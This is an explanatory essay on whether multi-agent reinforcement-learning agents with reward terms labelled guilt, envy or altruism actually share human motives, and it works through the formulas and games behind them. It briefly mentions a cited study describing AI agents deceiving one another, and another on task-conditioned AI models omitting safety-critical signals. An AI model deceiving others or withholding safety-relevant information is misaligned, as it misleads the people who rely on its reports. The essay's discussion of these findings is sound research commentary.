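# Do learning agents that behave like people share human motives?

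## What is claimed when a learning agent is called guilty, envious or altruistic?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several computer programs called agents learn by trial and error in a shared simulated world. One of its uses is to study cooperation. Researchers put agents into games where selfish play ruins the group, then look for changes to the agents that prevent this. Many of the changes that work have names from human psychology, such as "guilt", "envy", a "prosocial" orientation or a motivation to build a good reputation. Agents with these additions may clean a shared river, leave another player's property alone or fine those who take too much. When people do such things, observers usually explain it by their motives. Whether the same explanation applies to the agents depends on what happens inside them.

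### How the agents learn

At each step of a game, an agent receives an observation, such as the coloured pixels around it, and outputs an action, such as a step to the left. Its policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, and is stored in a neural network. The agent also receives an extrinsic reward, which is the game's score, such as 1 for each apple eaten. Training adjusts the network so that the policy collects more reward over time. Later rewards count for less, because a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number just below 1, often 0.99.

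When several agents learn at the same time, each one's environment keeps changing as the others change their behaviour. A common approach is to train each agent independently, with its own network and its own experience. The learning rule treats the other agents as part of the environment. Nothing in this basic set-up makes one agent's gains or losses matter to another.

A designer can add a social term to an agent's reward, a quantity that depends on how others fare. Researchers often call such terms "intrinsic motivation", a phrase that is less psychological than it sounds. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* that reinforcement learning researchers normally use the phrase for any interpretable term in a reward function. They add that such terms are mathematically equivalent to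 reward shaping, which means adding to the training reward so that an agent learns a desired behaviour sooner, or at all. The difference is in interpretation, since researchers picture an intrinsic motivation as a mechanism inside the agent.

### Games in which selfish play ruins the group

The textbook social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, if both defect they get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each instead of 3.

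Real dilemmas rarely consist of a single choice between two options. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, pointed out that cooperation takes time, comes in degrees and belongs to whole policies rather than single acts. They introduced the sequential social dilemma, a game over many steps in which selfish policies benefit each individual but leave the group worse off. Mutual cooperation must bring more reward than mutual defection or being exploited. There must also be a temptation to defect, called greed if exploiting cooperators brings more reward than joining them, or fear if being exploited brings less than mutual defection.

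In Gathering, a game designed by Leibo and colleagues, two agents with no social term in their reward collected apples and could fire a beam that put the rival out of play for a while. The agents fired more when apples were scarcer. Leibo and colleagues called this behavior "aggressiveness" and measured it by the rate of beam use. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a lay account of the research, likens the trained agents to "homo economicus", the calculating, self-interested person of economic theory.

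Two later games became standard tests for social terms. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used groups of five agents in both.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field and waste collects in a separate river. New waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and none grow once it reaches that limit. Every episode begins at the limit, so an agent has to clean before any agent can eat. Cleaning earns no reward and takes the cleaner away from the apples, and any agent can eat the apples that grow as a result. Each agent therefore does best if others clean, but if they all wait for that, none of them earns anything.

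Harvest is difficult because it requires restraint: an agent that picks apples quickly gains immediately but leaves the group with fewer later. An apple grows back only if other apples remain within two squares of the spot. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two and 0.005 with one. If the agents pick a patch bare, it stays bare until the 1,000-step episode ends.

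In both games, an agent can also fine another, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's. To confirm that the games were dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues disabled cleaning for some agents in Cleanup, barred some agents from sparse patches in Harvest, and compared the payoffs of cooperators and defectors.

Agents with only the extrinsic reward did badly in both games, Cleanup and Harvest. Other agents also had inequity aversion, a penalty for earning less than others (disadvantageous, nicknamed "envy") or more than others (advantageous, nicknamed "guilt"). In Cleanup, when agents had the "guilt" penalty, two of the five in a group came to do most of the cleaning. In Harvest, a single agent with the "envy" penalty could keep the apples from running out by fining the others.

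### From an act or a name to a motive

An observer who sees two agents leave the apples to clean a river, and who hears that their reward contains "guilt", may reason like this:

1. The agent acts as people do, or its reward carries the name of a human motive.
2. In people, such acts come from a certain motive.
3. So the agent has that motive.

A motive here means an internal state that makes an individual pursue an outcome and that explains its behaviour across situations. The argument that behaviour reveals such a state has drawn criticism well beyond apple games. *Trilemma* (2026), which describes AI agents as deceiving one another, restates an objection from recent work on misaligned AI that researchers observe a behaviour, name it with an everyday word for a mental state, and then treat the name as proof of that state.

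In step 1, what the agent does is better evidence than the name of a reward term, because its actions are facts about the agent, while a programmer chose the name before the agent had learned anything. Renaming "guilt" as "penalty B" would leave every number in the training run unchanged. Step 2 is also uncertain, since a person may clean a shared kitchen out of guilt, concern for appearances or annoyance at the dirt. Step 3 requires acts and motives to be linked in the agent as they are in people. The same link probably holds between two people because they have similar brains and upbringings, but an agent trained on a grid of apples shares neither with people.

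Some philosophers would put the burden of proof on those who deny the motive. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which is about language models, argues that it is appropriate by default to attribute mental states to an entity that appears to have a mind, although further evidence can defeat the attribution. On that view, the observer at the river may call the behaviour "guilt" until there is reason not to. Knowing that a designer wrote in a penalty to produce the behaviour does not show that the motive is absent, though it may seem a reason to doubt it, because human motives have causes too.

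An experiment with a game called Coins shows how readily people make this inference. Two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. Each coin adds 1 to the score of whoever picks it up, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also reduces that player's score by 2. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, trained agents with a social term called Social Value Orientation, which sets a target for how reward is divided between the agent and others. They made some agents "individualistic" and the rest "prosocial" by changing this target. They also made some agents clumsy by replacing half of their actions. Across three studies, 501 people played one-minute rounds with these agents and rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent each one was.

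The prosocial setting made agents seem much warmer, and clumsiness made them seem less competent. In the third study, each person played a single round with one agent, then chose between another round with it and a round alone. People's ratings of the agent predicted that choice better than their scores did. One participant wrote of a selfish agent, "They were being hateful and mean to me". The same person talked of wanting to download the program's code and erase the character, so they called the agent hateful even though they knew it was software. But hatred isn't needed to explain how the selfish agents played. They had learned to pick up coins and had never learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and a policy indifferent to the other player's losses would play the same way.

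Another participant, faced with an agent that was "too nice", felt bad and tried not to take many points from it. The person and the agent both held back from taking the other's coins. The person reported a feeling that went with this restraint, while the agent had a parameter setting and a policy. McKee and colleagues at one point call such agents "altruistic".

People also attribute human motives to things other than trained agents. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define anthropomorphism as the attribution of human-like properties to non-human entities. They cite the Heider–Simmel animation, in which viewers took the movements of simple geometric shapes for pursuit, fear and escape. Such judgements are good evidence about the people who make them. Freire and colleagues conclude that a machine's underlying capacity has to be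 assessed separately from its performance, not that every psychological description of a machine is wrong.

### Label, role and mechanism

The literature is less uniform than the three-step argument suggests. Authors who write "guilt" may be using a convenient label, claiming that a mathematical term plays a role similar to that of guilt in people, or claiming that the agent's internal mechanism resembles the human one.

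The 2018 inequity-aversion paper introduces its terms as labels, which only have to be useful: "Colloquially, these may be thought of as reductionist models of envy" and guilt. *Trilemma* defends this usage most fully, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. An observer who ascribes a goal to an agent after the first half of a run can forecast the second half much more easily. *Trilemma* therefore keeps the human vocabulary "while making no claim about the mental states" it would denote in a person.

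A stronger claim is that something in the agent plays the role that a motive plays in people. A survey by Mu, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond*, reports that "embedding human-like motives" such as fairness into agents' rewards can promote cooperation. Under this wording, the fairness term in the reward is itself a human-like motive, presumably because it pushes behaviour the way fairness does in people. The 2025 paper by Hughes and colleagues makes an equally strong claim more carefully, and compares its agents with human players. Groups of people playing Clean Up cooperated when they could identify one another but not when they were anonymous. Agents with a reputation term showed the same difference and, like the people, took turns cleaning. The researchers interpret the term as "a model of the human motivation to build a good reputation", but concede that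 other models might fit equally well and that reputation may not underpin human cooperation in the game.

Papers that compare an agent's mechanism with the brain's usually refer to mirror neurons, brain cells first identified in macaques that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes agents that have to regulate an internal state and can share food. They shared reliably only when the designers coupled their internal states; perceiving a partner's need was not enough. In a final experiment, an agent inferred its partner's state with a decoder learned from its own internal dynamics, a process that, according to the paper, "would better resemble the mirror neuron system". This compares one design with another and doesn't establish how closely the better one resembles that system. *Mirror-Neuron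 Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) makes a stronger claim, proposing that AI systems might "develop empathy through the mathematical principles underlying mirror neuron patterns", but it acknowledges that unresolved scientific questions prevent a complete link from mirror neurons to ethics.

Readers can rarely tell from the word alone which claim is being made, and the strength of the claim can change within a single paper. After introducing the word colloquially, the 2018 paper refers to "our guilty agents" without any hedge. Its supplement also lists better understanding what promotes cooperation in humans as a research aim, which would require "guilty" to be more than a label. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) write of "a human-like sense of guilt" in agents whose penalty they scaled by one number estimated from people's happiness ratings.

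The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) asks researchers to show how strong their evidence is by marking each headline claim as behavioural, functional or causal-mechanistic, and to avoid the language of intent unless they have causal-mechanistic evidence. It also asks for two to five rival explanations of the same behaviour. The 2018 paper itself gives one for a "guilty" agent in Cleanup, which is that the agent soon learns by trial and error that cleaning is the fastest way to shrink the penalty.

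### Two kinds of resemblance

Two systems resemble each other behaviourally when they act alike in given situations. This can be a demanding standard. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) defines human-likeness by behaviour, which includes patterns of error, uncertainty and the variation between people as well as the typical answer. The paper also acknowledges the philosopher Ned Block's old objection that a system could produce human-like outputs without any genuine cognitive processing.

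Mechanistic resemblance is likeness in the internal parts, operations and causal organisation that produce the behaviour. A system can behave like a person without resembling one mechanistically, and *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues for such a case. People absorbed in a task can miss something conspicuous in front of them, and AI models given a task likewise omit safety-critical signals that they would otherwise report. The paper attributes the human failure to limited capacity and the models' failure to the way a task conditions what they report.

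Establishing a mechanistic likeness is harder than denying one. Researchers who use a rodent's state to model a human condition must meet agreed criteria of validity. For machines, according to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), no one has yet specified what evidence would show that an internal state corresponds to a human process. The paper concerns sadness and anxiety in language models, which are trained on text full of descriptions of both. An agent in Cleanup was not trained on text about guilt, so it cannot be repeating such descriptions, but there is no agreed standard of evidence for it either.

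## What do reward terms named after human motives compute?

Reward terms with names such as "guilt", "envy" and "altruism" are short formulas, so anyone can work out by hand which outcomes raise or lower an agent's reward, then compare the results with what guilt, envy and altruism involve in people.

### Penalties for falling behind and getting ahead

The "guilt" and "envy" terms come from economics. In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of people who want money for themselves but also dislike unequal outcomes. Researchers have used it to explain behaviour in laboratory games such as the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous stranger. A purely selfish person would give nothing, but most people give between 10 and 50 per cent. In a game with N players, the model gives player i the utility

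Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here r is a player's payoff, and each sum runs over all the other players j. max(x, 0) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so the sum after α is the total amount by which player i is behind the players who earned more, and the sum after β is the total amount by which player i is ahead of those who earned less. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, which makes α larger than β. Hughes and colleagues, whose 2018 paper brought the model to learning agents, say the evidence for this is mixed.

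The original formula needs one final payoff for each player. In a game of many steps, rewards arrive at different times, so an agent that eats an apple at step 10 would be "ahead" at that moment and "behind" two steps later, when its neighbour eats one. Hughes and colleagues solved this by comparing running rewards. The running reward of agent j at step t is

eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

where γ is the discount factor and λ is another number that the designer sets. Old rewards fade out of the sum. If γλ were 0.9, for instance, an apple would count for 1 when the agent ate it, 0.9 a step later and about 0.35 after ten steps. The reward that the agent learns from is then

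uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − (α / (N − 1)) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − (β / (N − 1)) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

Suppose that one of five agents has a running reward of 6, while the others have 2, 2, 4 and 8. One agent is ahead of it, by 2, so with α set to 5, the "envy" term subtracts 5/4 × 2 = 2.5 from its reward for that step. Three agents are behind it, by 4, 4 and 2, so with β set to 0.05, the "guilt" term subtracts 0.05/4 × 10 = 0.125. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with these two weights. An apple adds 1 only once, but the penalties recur at every step until the gaps close or fade.

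The running rewards are the only inputs to the penalties. Hughes and colleagues also let every agent observe everyone's running reward at each step, so no agent had to infer the others' rewards.

### Adding the other agent's reward

A simpler approach is to give an agent a share of its partner's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used the formula

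Uᵢ = (1 − α) × Rᵢ + α × Rⱼ

In this formula, α is the weight on the partner's reward. An agent is labelled selfish if α is 0, prosocial if α is 0.5 and selfless if α is 1.

They tested the formula in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. Suppose each player gains 2 from a joint hunt and loses 2 from hunting alone, while foraging gives a player 1 whatever the other does. A selfish player should then hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75 per cent likely to hunt. The threshold falls to 37.5 per cent for a prosocial player, because half of the partner's loss from hunting alone now counts against foraging.

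Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising α for either player widens the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt. They wanted this partly because a designer who controls one agent, and cares only about that agent's payoff, may still do better by making it prosocial. They also advised against values of α close to 1, because a nearly selfless agent may learn a policy that is bad for itself and inefficient for the pair. With α at 0.5 or below, an agent gives up reward only if its partner gains at least as much.

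### Aiming for a division of rewards

Social Value Orientation, or SVO, is a psychological measure of how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists the main types. Individualistic people maximise their own outcome, competitive people maximise the difference between their outcome and others', prosocial people maximise the collective outcome, and altruistic people maximise the benefit to others.

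Behind the version for agents is interdependence theory, from social psychology. It holds that people do not act directly on the payoffs that the rules of a game give them. They first transform those payoffs according to their preferences about who gets what, then choose on the basis of the transformed payoffs. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, treated an agent's combined reward as the counterpart of these transformed payoffs. They expressed the division of rewards as an angle,

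θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

and penalised the agent for any distance between this angle and a target T:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |T − θ|

The target angle T is the agent's social value orientation (SVO). McKee and colleagues call agents individualistic if T is 0°, prosocial if it is 45° and altruistic if it is 90°. They set the weight w to 0.1 in Cleanup and 0.2 in a version of Harvest.

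In the earlier example, the agent has 6 and the others average 4, which gives an angle of about 34°. If the agent is prosocial, that is 11° from its target. The angle depends only on the ratio, so it would be the same if everyone had ten times as much or a tenth as much. A prosocial agent therefore receives no penalty when all the agents are equally poor, whereas a prosocial person, on the psychological definition, wants the total to be large.

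An individualistic person is indifferent to what others get, but an agent with the "individualistic" target of 0° receives a penalty whenever the others earn anything. It can reduce the penalty by earning more itself or by making the others earn less. If their average fell from 4 to 2, for example, the angle would fall from 34° to 18°. The agent would be indifferent to the others' earnings only if the penalty had a weight of zero.

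An "altruistic" agent reaches its target of 90° only if the others have something and it has nothing. If it threw away half of its 6, it would move from 56° to 37° away from the target without benefiting anyone. It also still gets the full extrinsic reward for each apple it eats, because rᵢ stays in the formula. A selfless agent, as Peysakhovich and Lerer defined it, gets no reward for its own apples.

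When McKee and colleagues trained populations of only altruistic agents, most of the agents worked for the others and a few took most of the apples. In the Harvest game, these populations earned far more in total than individualistic ones, but scored only 0.29 for equality, compared with 0.90 for the individualistic ones, on a scale where 1 means equal shares. The few takers went against their own targets because some agent had to receive what the rest gave up. McKee and colleagues point out that interdependence theorists had described a similar problem in people, where two players who both try to maximise the other's outcome often do worse than if only one of them did.

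### Estimating how another agent is doing

All of these formulas take the other agents' rewards as inputs, and the simulation supplies them. People have no such access to how rewarding an experience is for someone else. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents that had to manage without it. During training, each agent received the others' observations and actions but only its own rewards. It then went through four steps:

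1. It learned to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
2. It applied this predictor to another agent's observations and actions, which gave the reward it would have received in that agent's place.
3. It added these estimates into a running reward for each of the others.
4. It used the running rewards in an ordinary social term.

Mohamed and colleagues tried several social terms, including inequity aversion and a benevolent term, which rewards an agent in proportion to the others' average running reward. They either added the term to the agent's reward or used the estimates to change how strongly training reinforced each action. Some agents also had a look-ahead that estimated another agent's future reward. The look-ahead matters in Cleanup, where an agent that has just cleaned the river has received little reward recently, even though apples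 are about to grow.

The tests used Cleanup, a harvesting game called Commons Harvest, and a short game called Escape Room. In Escape Room, each agent at the door gets a reward of 10 if at least three of the five agents pull a lever at the same moment, but pulling the lever reduces an agent's reward by 1. The best possible total is 17. The table shows total group reward, averaged over eight training runs that Mohamed and colleagues had not used for tuning.

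| Social term | Source of others' rewards | Escape Room | Cleanup | Poorest agent in Cleanup | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 |
| Benevolent | True rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 |
| Benevolent, in the learning update | Own predictor | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 |
| Inequity aversion, with look-ahead | Own predictor | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 |

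In Escape Room and Cleanup, estimated rewards were enough for agents to learn to cooperate. Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup did better with estimates than with true rewards, and their poorest member earned more than twice as much. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the true rewards hindered the agents, because one that had just eaten seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning. But the agents with true rewards also had no look-ahead, so the difference may not come from the rewards alone, and the researchers say they did not test their explanation directly.

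The evidence from Commons Harvest is weaker. Agents with the benevolent term and estimated rewards earned about twice as much as agents with no social term, but less than those with true rewards. Control agents, whose own rewards were rescaled without using any information about the others, earned 302. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards earned less than that, so their small gain in this game isn't evidence that the estimates helped. The large negative total for inequity-averse agents with true rewards came from fining.

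### Is this empathy?

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, estimating how another person is doing, from motivational empathy, the drive to care about that person and help. Mohamed and colleagues argue that earlier social reward terms modelled only motivational empathy, because the agents were given the estimate. Their own agents have to make the estimate by imagining themselves in the other's situation, as some theorists think people do.

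This brings the agents closer to human empathy in one respect, because each agent now estimates how others are doing from its own experience and can therefore be wrong. An agent that has never reached the door in Escape Room cannot infer that reaching it is good for another agent.

However, the agents have an advantage over people, who have to work out what someone else can see. Each agent receives the other's observations, already arranged from the other's point of view. When Mohamed and colleagues limited every agent's view to a small window, inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead and no memory earned nothing in Cleanup, although they still estimated the others' rewards almost perfectly. The look-ahead failed because it had to judge positions on parts of the map that the agent had not seen from there.

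The agent also estimates only the reward for an event, such as eating an apple, and not what the other agent believes, expects or intends. It assumes that the event is worth as much to the other agent as to itself. People tend to assume this too and correct for it too little, but the agent cannot correct for it at all. Mohamed and colleagues ran a test in which two of five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The test could not show whether the assumption misleads the agents, because even agents that received the true rewards did not divide the apples according to value.

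A person who helps out of empathy is normally responding to the other's situation at that moment, whereas the agent uses its predictor to calculate social terms only during training. After that, its policy acts on its own observation alone, so the design doesn't require it to consider how others are doing when it turns towards the river. The motivational half of empathy is again a formula with a weight the designer chose.

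### Guilt in people

In *Guilt in Games* (2007), the economists Battigalli and Dufwenberg start from a psychological account of guilt by Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton. On this account, people typically feel guilty because they have harmed someone they have a relationship with. Guilt is unpleasant, and people who feel it for hurting a partner or failing to meet the partner's expectations change their behaviour in ways that tend to preserve the relationship.

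Battigalli and Dufwenberg model guilt as two kinds of preference. A player with simple guilt dislikes letting others down, which means giving them less than they expected. A player with guilt from blame dislikes it when others think he meant to let them down. Both preferences therefore depend on beliefs.

The 2018 "guilt" term does not include expectations, so it can penalize the agent when it shouldn't and fail to penalize it when it should. If the agent has 6 and a neighbour has 2, as the neighbour expected, the agent has not let the neighbour down, but the term still penalizes the agent for the gap of 4. If the neighbour with 8 expected 10 and lost the difference because of something the agent did, the agent has reason to feel guilty on Battigalli and Dufwenberg's account, but the term applies no penalty because the agent has less than the neighbour.

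The "guilt" term also leaves out responsibility. Suppose another agent fines one of the neighbours who have 2, taking away 50. The first agent had no part in this, but the gap between it and that neighbour grows by 50, and its penalty rises from 0.125 to 0.75. People sometimes feel guilty about advantages they did nothing to get, as survivors of accidents may, so the term has something in common with guilt here. But a person can usually tell causing a loss from escaping one, while the agent's penalty depends only on the gap.

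Repair is the part of guilt that the term comes closest to reproducing. In Cleanup, agents with the term learned to clean, which helped those with less. But the penalty would also fall, from 0.125 to 0.05, if the agent simply lost 2 of its 6 and nobody was better off. A guilty person who burned some of their own money would not normally think they had made amends.

These gaps come from the choice of formula. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's guilt is also a quantity in a utility function, and a designer could in principle build a reward term from it by giving agents estimates of what the others expect. That term would have more of the structure of guilt than the 2018 term. Building it would not settle whether an agent trained with it would feel guilty, or have anything inside it that works like guilt.

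### Envy and altruism in people

Envy, in the ordinary sense, is a painful response to a particular person who has something one wants. It can lead the envious person to work harder, or to wish the other would lose what they have. It differs from resentment, which involves a belief that the other's advantage is unfair.

The "envy" term contains the comparison and allows for both responses. In the example, the penalty would fall by 1.25 whether the agent earned 1 more or the agent with 8 earned 1 less. Fining the richest agent would lower the agent's own reward by 1 but remove the whole penalty of 2.5, so an agent with only this term would gain overall on that same step. Hughes and colleagues found that agents with the term would also take away another player's apples for no extrinsic gain, which looks like the destructive side of envy.

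The term depends only on the total, not on what the other agent has or whether it deserves it. It also doesn't distinguish envy from resentment, since an agent that fines a greedy neighbour in Harvest does what either an envious person or an indignant person without envy might do. It does differ from a competitive orientation, because it drops to zero once the agent has caught up, whereas a competitive person wants to pull further ahead.

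SVO research defines altruism as a preference for maximising other people's benefit. In everyday use, the word also implies wanting that benefit for its own sake and being willing to give something up for it. Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula is the closest match of those here because it includes the partner's reward directly, so a gain to the partner counts even if the agent never benefits from it. They chose the formula partly because they were interested in the agent's own long-run payoff, but this doesn't weaken the match, since that interest is not part of the formula. Similarly, evolution may have favoured kindness for reasons that kind people don't have in mind.

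The formula represents the other agent's good only as a score. A person who helps a friend move house may know what the friend needs, and that it differs from what the friend asked for. The SVO penalty at 90° is even less like this concern for a friend, since an agent can reduce the penalty by lowering its own reward.

| Term | Human state | Components it has | Components it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
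| Penalty for being ahead | Guilt | A cost tied to others having less; an incentive to change behaviour | Responsibility for harm, others' expectations, blame, repair as opposed to mere levelling |
| Penalty for being behind | Envy | Comparison with those who have more; an incentive to catch up or pull them down | A particular desired thing, any judgement of whether the advantage is deserved |
| Share of partner's reward | Altruism | Value placed directly on the other's gain; acceptance of a cost | A notion of the other's needs apart from reward |
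| SVO penalty with a target of 90° | Altruism | A preference for others having the larger share | Concern for how much others have; it rewards self-deprivation that helps nobody |
| Social term with self-referenced estimates | Empathy | An estimate of the other's outcome based on the agent's own experience | Beliefs and intentions of the other, allowance for different values, a required estimate at the time of acting |

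The table covers only the structure that a formula could in principle capture. None of the formulas contains a feeling, which is unsurprising for reward formulas.

### Names that claim too much

Researchers were arguing about such names long before agents played Cleanup. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) accused his own field of using "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine, in a column about the paper for programmers, explains these as names in a program taken from grand concepts, such as "theorem" or "understand". A programmer who has named a procedure "understand" may come to believe that it understands. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful mnemonics* (2026) contrasts such names with a neutral label like "G0034".

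A neutral label helps test whether a reward term's formula resembles the motive it is named after. Suppose a paper defined G0034 as 0.05 times an agent's average lead over the others, counting its lead over any agent ahead of it as zero, and subtracted G0034 from the agent's reward. A reader who hadn't seen the word "guilt" used for this term would probably take it for a small penalty for being ahead. The same reader might well recognise Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula as a kind of altruism without being told, because counting someone else's gain as one's own is a large part of what "altruism" means.

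In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) renewed the complaint for modern machine learning. They describe "suggestive definitions", in which researchers coin a technical term whose everyday meaning carries connotations they haven't argued for. Their examples include techniques called "curiosity" and "fear". They argue that once such a name has a technical meaning, every later paper will confuse readers whether it uses the name or replaces it.

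Two studies use the name SVO for different reward terms. In McKee and colleagues' 2020 paper, it is a penalty that depends on the ratio of rewards, and it can go up when someone earns more. Mohamed and colleagues cite that paper for their SVO term, but theirs is a weighted sum of the agent's own reward and the others' average. If both weights are positive, this sum always goes up when anyone earns more. Someone who read that "agents with SVO" cooperated in both studies could easily assume that the agents had been trained on the same reward term.

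Lipton and Steinhardt accept that a suggestive name can point to a fruitful source of inspiration if researchers qualify it properly. Hughes and colleagues can claim to have qualified their names properly, since they introduced "guilt" and "envy" as colloquial names for "reductionist models" and cited Colin Camerer's book *Behavioral Game Theory* for the comparison. A reductionist model leaves things out on purpose, so the lack of some component of guilt is not an objection to it.

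This is a good reply to the charge that they mistook a penalty for an emotion, but a less convincing defence of the word "guilt", because a reduction should keep the part that matters most. On Battigalli and Dufwenberg's account, the most important part of guilt is having let someone down, and the 2018 term drops it. The term keeps a dislike of having more than others, which people may also have and which may sometimes accompany guilt. Fehr and Schmidt's name for this dislike, "aversion to advantageous inequity", is clumsier than "guilt" but describes the calculation correctly.

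## Why do agents with these terms cooperate?

A social term can lead an agent to cooperate by making cooperation more rewarding than defection. It can also give the agent feedback within a few steps about consequences that would otherwise take hundreds of steps to appear. In the first case, training rewards the agent for how others fare, which is at least the kind of thing a social motive responds to. In the second, the agent might be learning to collect apples for itself, and the term would only speed up that learning.

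### How a social term changes the payoffs

In an example prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0. The table shows what one player receives with and without a social term.

| Own choice / other's choice | Game's payoff | Plus the other's payoff | Minus a "guilt" penalty with weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 6 | 3 |
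| Defect / cooperate | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Defect / defect | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With the game's own payoffs, a player gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other player does. If the player's reward also includes the other player's full payoff, cooperating gives the higher reward, whatever the other player does. Peysakhovich and Lerer's "prosocial" setting has the same effect because it halves each of these combined rewards, which leaves their order unchanged. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which relates game theory to reinforcement learning, uses the same change as an example and calls the result "a different game with a different answer".

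A smaller weight on the other player's payoff is enough to produce cooperation. With a weight of w, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 3w for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when w is at least 2/3. Against a defector, the player gets 5w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when w is at least 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant when w is at least 2/3, meaning that the player never does better by defecting.

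The "guilt" penalty works differently because it applies only to a player who is ahead. A player who exploits a cooperator leads by 5, so a guilt weight of β reduces its payoff from 5 to 5 − 5β. Once β reaches 0.4, that is no more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But a player facing a defector is never ahead, so it gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting however large β is. Two defectors therefore have no reason to change.

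The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the better choice only if the partner is likely enough to cooperate too. With a guilt weight of 0.6, the partner has to be at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate, and with a weight of 1, 25 per cent is enough. Two "guilty" agents that start out defecting can therefore keep defecting permanently.

"Envy" on its own makes cooperating less attractive. A player still gets 5 for exploiting a cooperator, but the exploited player's payoff falls from 0 to −5α, where α is the envy weight. Envy can support cooperation only if the game gives the envious player a way to act. Suppose the exploited player could give up 1 to take 50 from the defector, as agents can in Cleanup and Harvest. With α at 5, doing so would raise the exploited player's reward from −25 to −1. The defector would lose far more than it had gained, so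 it would have a reason to stop even without a social term of its own.

### How large the term has to be

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add α times the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which the best outcome for the group is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its choice alone. In the dilemma above, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 6α for cooperating and 5 + 5α for defecting, so the level is 2. At that level, a player counts its own payoff three times and the other's twice, so the other's payoff has 2/3 the weight of its own, as before.

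If a lone defector got only 4, as in the textbook example earlier, the selfishness level would be 0.5, and the weight on the other player's payoff needed for cooperation would be 1/3. An agent with a weight of 1/2 would cooperate in this milder game but exploit a cooperator in the harsher one, even though it cared equally about the other player in both. An observer who saw only one of the games could easily take the agent for an altruist or an egoist, depending on which game it was.

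Apt and Schäfer require only that some equilibrium be best for the group, so a bad equilibrium may remain alongside it. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, worked out when this happens. They write the selfishness level as (T − R) / (2R − T), where T is the lone defector's payoff and R is the payoff for mutual cooperation. The payoff for mutual defection doesn't appear in this formula, but it determines whether mutual defection remains stable. If that payoff is no more than T − R, which is 2 here, a social term at the selfishness level removes the dilemma. If two defectors got 2.5 each instead of 1, the level would still be 2, but neither would gain by being the only one to switch to cooperation.

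In some games no weight is large enough. Apt and Schäfer found an infinite selfishness level for the tragedy of the commons, a standard model of an overused shared resource. Harvest is a similar problem, but it has many steps and its own rules, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Roesch and colleagues extended the measure to two-player games of many steps by taking the highest level found in any critical state, but they had to choose α by hand for their experiments in Cleanup and Harvest.

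### Rewards that only help an agent to learn

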